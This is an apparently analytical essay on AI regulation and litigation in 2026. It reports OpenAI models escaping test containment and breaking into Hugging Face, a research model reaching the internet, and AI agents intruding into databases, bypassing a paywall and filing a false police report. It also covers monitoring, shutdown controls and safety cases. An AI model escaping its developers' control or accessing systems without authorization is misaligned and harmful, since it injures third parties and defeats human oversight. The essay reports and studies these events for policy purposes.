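| EU AI Act (2024) | Risk assessments by developers of the largest models, and strict rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring | EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Partly in force, including the rules for the largest models |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans | The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based largely on notice and human review | Never took effect, with the replacement due in January 2027 |
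| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | It replaced the vetoed SB 1047 and left out that bill's duty of care | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | A safety framework, incident reports and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | The governor's amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

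Colorado's law is the weakest evidence that rules can precede harm, because people had already complained for years about biased hiring software, and discrimination by one employer is not a catastrophe. But the law is the only one in the table that would have made reasonable care a general duty for private companies, and it didn't last long enough to apply to anyone.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators turned from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 is an example, and TensorFeed lists its main duties. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain what part outsiders played in evaluating it. The law also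 protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

None of this stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, as long as it follows the framework it wrote. The law mainly makes it risky for a company to depart from its published policy.

The reports that SB 53 requires also depend more on harm having already happened than they appear to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the state laws involve actual harm, such as death or injury, with an exception for some models that deceive their developers. Outside that exception, a company might not have to report a model that broke into another firm's computers if nobody got hurt. The federal draft that the paper compares with these laws did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

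The laws have had some effect on companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for large models. Because the document applies parts of the existing Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, it is better evidence that the laws made OpenAI explain its practices than that they made it more careful.

### The July 2026 incident

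In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI had anticipated the danger. Seven months earlier, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, had reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. But its safety framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and it had not yet put any model in that category. The incident happened below that threshold, during a test before any release.

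OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. It also isolated risky research work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to many more training runs and tests. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert about it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

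eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, and was preparing a new version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* added that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold while the company upgraded the systems they ran on.

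In September OpenAI turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model can't reach the internet during training, support this with the results of simulated attacks, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on critics. Safety cases are meant to prevent harm before it happens, but their use spread largely because of a disaster. British regulators made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

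OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. Around the same time, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time. This was only about a month after OpenAI had announced its stronger controls, which had evidently left gaps. The second pause ended on October 1.

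In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out stricter rules for three stages: research, internal use and public release. The most capable models now train without live internet access, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A research model's output must stop within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

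### Was OpenAI reacting to harm?

OpenAI's changes were mostly a reaction to the July incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the August pause to the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, and the framework would have required extra safeguards for Astra even without the incident. But two other steps look like reactions to the incident: OpenAI began isolating research work immediately afterward, and it extended its monitoring to models less capable than Astra.

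AI capabilities have also changed the political debate without anyone being harmed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in AI policy discussions afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. The announcement worked rather like one of Birkland's focusing events.

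The first company policies and several laws came before the catastrophes they address, so it is false that AI safety frameworks come only after harm. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that developers and legislators have been willing to publish plans in advance but have made large sacrifices mainly after something went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about pausing in 2023, but OpenAI's long pauses came in 2026, after its models had escaped. There are exceptions. Companies have also held back models because of test results, and Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

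The harm also has to become public before it can influence anyone outside the company. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had broken into a German website in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's officials reportedly learned of this weeks before the public did. If a law had required companies to report such near misses promptly, legislators might have been warned earlier.

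### Three proposals in Congress

Congress was also quick to introduce bills after the July incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

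The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, July 23, but it was not written in response to the incident. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were already working on a broader bill, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in early June. Like Senator Copeland's drug bill in 1937, it was ready when the accident happened. The original version required outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and placed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

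AI safety bills can stall even after they are drafted. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two of them through the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Senate negotiators were also discussing a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, in which leading companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. It has since given them until December 31 to hire the auditors.

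By early December there were three major proposals. Trahan had revised FRONTIER, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what would make the government act.

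| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would test the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | A finding that a model is dangerous | Independent organizations | Block the model, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | Independent organizations | Withhold the approval that every release would need |
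| SAFE AI (discussion draft) | A plan to release a model or use it inside the company, or capabilities growing too fast | Government evaluators working inside the company | Enforce safety standards, block a model, order an emergency halt or limit the pace of development |

The MONITOR bill would keep a model unreleased until someone approved it, like a new drug after 1962, while the FRONTIER bill would apparently let a developer go ahead unless the government found a danger, which is closer to the 1938 drug law. An overworked regulator would therefore delay safe models under MONITOR and miss dangerous ones under FRONTIER. Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide under the 1938 law, but she had to keep objecting.

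Approval before release would not have prevented the July incident, because the models escaped during internal tests. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering that stage. It would require testing before a company used a model internally, and the regulator could require a certain level of human oversight during development. But testing whether a model is dangerous can itself go wrong, so the rules also have to cover how developers run their tests.

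The bill's sponsors clearly had such incidents in mind. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Senator Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. So even a law that came before any AI catastrophe could be a reaction to the harm done by an earlier technology.

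In an analysis of another federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. It noted that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The drug lag is a good reason to take staffing seriously. If a regulator had ten evaluators who worked together and took three months on each model, they could check four models a year, and a fifth developer would have to wait for lack of staff.

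The same analysis argued that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences. The SAFE AI Act includes liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face. Unlike most of the bill, this rule applies after harm has occurred, and it would give developers a reason to look for dangers that the official tests had missed.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic had asked for stronger regulation for years, so its draft suggests that companies that agree rules are needed may still disagree about who should have to prove what.

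None of the three proposals is law, and Congress is very unlikely to pass any of them before its term ends in early January. Democrats, who sponsor most of them, are due to take control of Congress that month, but President Trump could veto a bill.

### When it makes sense to wait for evidence

OpenAI's rules support Dickinson's worry about acting early. The company knew its models better than any legislator, yet its 2023 framework was out of date in under three years. If Congress had written that framework into law, developers might now be obeying obsolete thresholds while the real danger came from tests. Waiting also lets people use a product that may turn out to be safe. The AI equivalent of Peltzman's lost drugs might be a model that could have found a treatment a year sooner.

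The argument against waiting for harm before making rules is that people can't correct some mistakes afterwards. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a year of study would reveal whether it is. Holding it back for that year would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits. If the developer releases it and it is dangerous, it does $40 billion of damage in the first year.

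If the developer can withdraw the model as soon as the damage becomes clear, the expected harm is 10 percent of $40 billion, or $4 billion. Releasing the model and watching closely is cheaper than waiting. But if anyone can download the model, nobody can withdraw it. If it would then do the same damage every year for ten years, the expected harm rises to $40 billion, even though the chance that the model is dangerous is still 10 percent. In that case, the year of study is easily worth its cost.

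When a harm is reversible, it often makes sense to release a product, watch it and let the courts compensate the injured. The absence of a past disaster is a poor reason to do nothing about an irreversible harm, because the first disaster may do damage that can't be undone. People disagree, however, about which kind of harm they face. Developers tend to think they can always switch their models off, but the July incident is a reminder that a model may get out of the systems its developer controls.

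Near misses can supply evidence without a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident did limited damage compared with the disasters that safety researchers fear, but it showed that containment could fail. A law could require developers to report every such failure, whether or not anyone was hurt, and could tighten the rules automatically if failures became more common. OpenAI itself recommends setting some safeguards now and strengthening them as experience grows. That is sensible, but progress will be slow if legislators must amend the law each time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it, while OpenAI needed two long pauses in less than three months. People who think that is too slow have begun to turn to the courts. A suit filed in November 2026 against the developers of the most advanced models seeks action before harm occurs.

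## Whether a court can act before the harm

An American court can stop an activity before it harms anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste dump that had not hurt anyone. The state had given the dump a permit, but it lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. After a 104-day trial, the trial judge had ordered the company to dig up the waste and remove it.

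Courts can therefore act before harm occurs. But they usually want stronger evidence of a future harm than a legislature does, and they are much more willing to stop one dangerous act than to supervise an industry.

### What a plaintiff has to show

Suppose Carl's neighbor learns, before he attacks her, that Larkspur's chatbot keeps agreeing with him that she is dangerous. She asks a judge for an injunction making Larkspur close his account.

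She needs standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute. Federal courts are strict about this when the injury has not happened yet. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers choked a driver unconscious during a traffic stop. The US Supreme Court held that he could not get an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Carl's neighbor has a stronger case for standing if he has named her. A stranger who fears that some Larkspur user may turn violent would probably have no standing.

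She must also show that a serious injury is likely and that money could not remedy it afterwards. The second part is easy to show, since damages cannot undo a stabbing. The judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

How much Carl's neighbor has to prove depends on how long the order would last. A temporary restraining order lasts days or weeks, and a judge can grant one in an emergency on written statements, sometimes before hearing from the other side. She might get one within a day. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and can last until the case ends. A permanent injunction comes only after the plaintiff has won, so she would first have to prove that Larkspur had broken the law.

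In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, gave a formula for deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The judge should grant it if P × H₁ is greater than (1 − P) × H₂, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff without the injunction, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant with it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Carl will do his neighbor $5 million of harm before the trial, so H₁ is $3 million. Even if the neighbor has only a 20 percent chance of winning, her side of the formula comes to $600,000. Losing one customer might cost Larkspur $200, so its side comes to 80 percent of that, or $160.

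### One alleged stalker's account

In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco court for much the same order. She sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and had sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. By her account, police had arrested him in January on felony charges that included assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and a mental health facility later released him because of a procedural failure by the state.

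On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order that kept the man's account blocked until a May 6 hearing on a longer injunction. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Kahn also gave OpenAI four days to hand over the man's chat logs to her lawyers.

This case was about as easy to decide as such cases get. The danger came from one man, the woman could explain why she expected him to return to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had suspended the account five days earlier, so the order placed almost no burden on the company. Kahn also did not have to decide whether OpenAI had been careless or how it should design a chatbot.

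The order was also partly a reaction to past conduct, since the man had allegedly harassed her for months and that history made the future danger believable. OpenAI said it suspended the account when it first heard of the situation. She alleged that its software had flagged and deactivated the account in August 2025, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company failed to act on her own complaint. If she is right, OpenAI had plenty of time to act before she needed a judge. Blocking one account also gives her only limited protection, because the man could open another or use a different chatbot.

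### The suit to freeze AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits made a much larger request to the same court. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The law covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a plaintiff can sue before the practice begins.

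EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the order the nonprofits want. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research toward more capable systems.

The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

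- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts from incidents that have allegedly already happened. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI allegedly did not discover for days. The complaint also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

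The hacking accusation fits existing law best, but computer crime statutes generally punish people who act knowingly, and nobody told OpenAI's models to target Hugging Face. No California statute forbids building a more intelligent machine, so the nonprofits rely largely on public nuisance for that accusation. They argue that the companies endanger everyone's health and interfere with property such as computer systems.

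The order doesn't match these incidents very well, because existing models allegedly caused all of them and the companies could keep selling those models. If the limit applies to each company separately, it would also protect whichever company was ahead in November, because a company with a weaker model could never catch up.

A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits told the court that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the group did not spend the money on the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

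Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No judge appears to have ruled on any part of the suit by early December.

### Using the companies' own words

Much of the complaint consists of statements by the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has said that AI could destroy civilization. These statements help the plaintiffs because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist, and courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against it.

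Some of these statements are weaker evidence than they look. The nonprofits quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." The plaintiff in an earlier suit against OpenAI quoted the same remark in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but admitted that Altman was probably joking. Amodei was serious, but his personal forecast about the whole future of AI is poor evidence that the next Claude model will hurt anyone.

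The most useful statement for the nonprofits may be one Anthropic made in a securities filing two days before the suit. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Although such warnings are routine, this one helps the nonprofits argue that money would be an inadequate remedy, because a defendant has come close to conceding it.

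### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. They feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that the American agencies helping to pay for the collider should have studied its environmental effects first.

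The trial judge dismissed the case that September. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so the law requiring such studies did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown only a speculative fear. The judges added that even if the Earth were destroyed, the government's failure to write a study would not be the cause, since a European organization ran the machine. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that the plaintiff had to explain coherently how the feared disaster would happen, however large it might be.

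The nonprofits have a better case than the collider's opponents had, in two respects. First, the companies they blame are building the technology, and most are based in California. Second, physicists could point to cosmic rays that had struck the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without harm, and the people running the collider said it was safe. Nobody has a comparable reason to think advanced AI is safe, and several of the people building it say it may not be. Still, the nonprofits have to connect models that broke into a few databases to the end of humanity, and every step after the break-ins is a prediction.

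An earlier suit did delay a feared technology. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from releasing genetically engineered bacteria in a potato field to protect the crop from frost. The judge ruled against the experiment because the government had approved it without the environmental review that federal law required, not because the bacteria had been found dangerous. The scientists ran the test in 1987, and the feared damage never came. The judge only had to check whether the government had met a statute's requirements before giving approval, whereas no statute requires an AI company to get approval before it trains a model.

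### Is a speculative harm enough?

Posner's formula can justify stopping something because of a small chance of an enormous harm. Suppose a one-year freeze would cost $100 billion if it turned out to be unjustified, and the nonprofits have a 10 percent chance of winning at trial. The expected cost of wrongly granting the freeze is then 90 percent of $100 billion, or $90 billion. Suppose also that the freeze would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe that year is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 trillion. The cost of wrongly refusing the freeze is 10 percent of that, or $100 billion, so the judge should grant it. If the chance is half a percent, the cost of wrongly refusing drops to $50 billion, and the judge should refuse. No expert witness could reliably tell a judge whether the chance is 1 percent or half a percent.

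American courts mostly avoid this problem by requiring that the harm be likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of Navy sonar on whales, the US Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm does not justify a preliminary injunction. California's courts will accept weaker evidence of harm from a plaintiff with a stronger legal claim, but they also won't act only because a plaintiff fears harm.

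This rule is sensible for ordinary disputes, because otherwise anyone with a frightening story could shut down a rival. It is much harder to defend when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, since people routinely take precautions against unlikely disasters. One judge in the *Wilsonville* case wrote separately that a smaller chance of harm should be enough when the harm would be severe. That seems right in principle, but someone still has to estimate that chance. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits will work.

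### Should a judge set the terms?

States are asking courts to act, as the nonprofits are. In September Florida sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) describes it as covering both new models and minors' use of ChatGPT. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a limit on AI that improves itself, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

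| Who asked | Order sought | What a judge would have to assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in San Francisco | Keep one man's account blocked | Whether he endangered her | Granted temporarily in April 2026 |
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards, and no minors on ChatGPT | Whether the safeguards are independent and good enough | Pending in mid-November |
| Eight other states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Whether a model has the right values | Early stage |
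| Four nonprofits | No models more capable than the best in November 2026 | Which of two models is more capable | Early stage |

The last two would be very hard to enforce. A new model might be better at programming and worse at medicine, and the best model in November may have been one no outsider had seen. Researchers do not agree on how to check a model's values, let alone whose values to use. Florida's order would at least let a judge leave the technical work to outside experts, as the Meta settlement does with its auditor.

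A judge also has to consider whether regulators or elected officials should make the decision instead. California courts can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to act as a regulator or settle complex economic policy. The companies will surely cite the veto of SB 1047 and argue that the nonprofits want a judge to impose the kind of limits an elected governor rejected. The order would not bind developers in China, and the millions of people who might benefit from a better model are not represented in the case.

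On the other side, the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law in broad terms so that courts could deal with practices it had not foreseen. Conduct is not exempt just because no other statute forbids it. The veto of SB 1047 left dangerous releases unregulated but did not make them legal. Judges also rule on medicine and engineering that they could not practice. The law professor Eric Johnson, writing about the collider in 2009, suggested that a judge who can't follow the physics can still look at whether the people vouching for safety have a stake in the answer. AI companies plainly have a stake in whether their own models are judged safe.

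Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks, in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, that the evidence of danger is considerably stronger than the case for this particular order. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them, because they can test and monitor the risks. That is the best argument for a narrower order than a freeze. A judge could, for example, forbid a company to test a model's hacking ability on any computer connected to the internet. Such an order would respond to an accident that has already happened and could plausibly happen again, and an inspector could check compliance.

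OpenAI would probably say it has already made changes like these. When Florida filed its motion, the company replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. The pause ended three days later. A promise like this can persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but judges know a company can break its promise, and they can punish it for that only if they have issued an order.

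A court order might even help companies that want to slow down, because obeying a judge is much easier to defend than making a deal with competitors. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to hold back development.

### What the nonprofits could gain by losing

The nonprofits will probably not get their freeze, but they could still get internal documents about escapes and near misses. If the case survives a demurrer, discovery may give them these documents before they lose at trial, and some could become public. If a judge dismisses the case at the start because the nonprofits have not lost money or property, they will get no documents. But that ruling would not decide whether the companies' conduct is lawful, and California's attorney general could bring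 the same claim without showing such a loss.

A defeat on appeal could block later cases, even ones with a narrower request and better evidence, because a California appeals court might hold that the risk of a future catastrophe can never be a public nuisance.

The companies may also win with an argument that helps their opponents. Their most natural defense is that only a legislature should decide how fast AI develops. They would find it awkward to tell a judge that and then tell Congress that no new law is needed.
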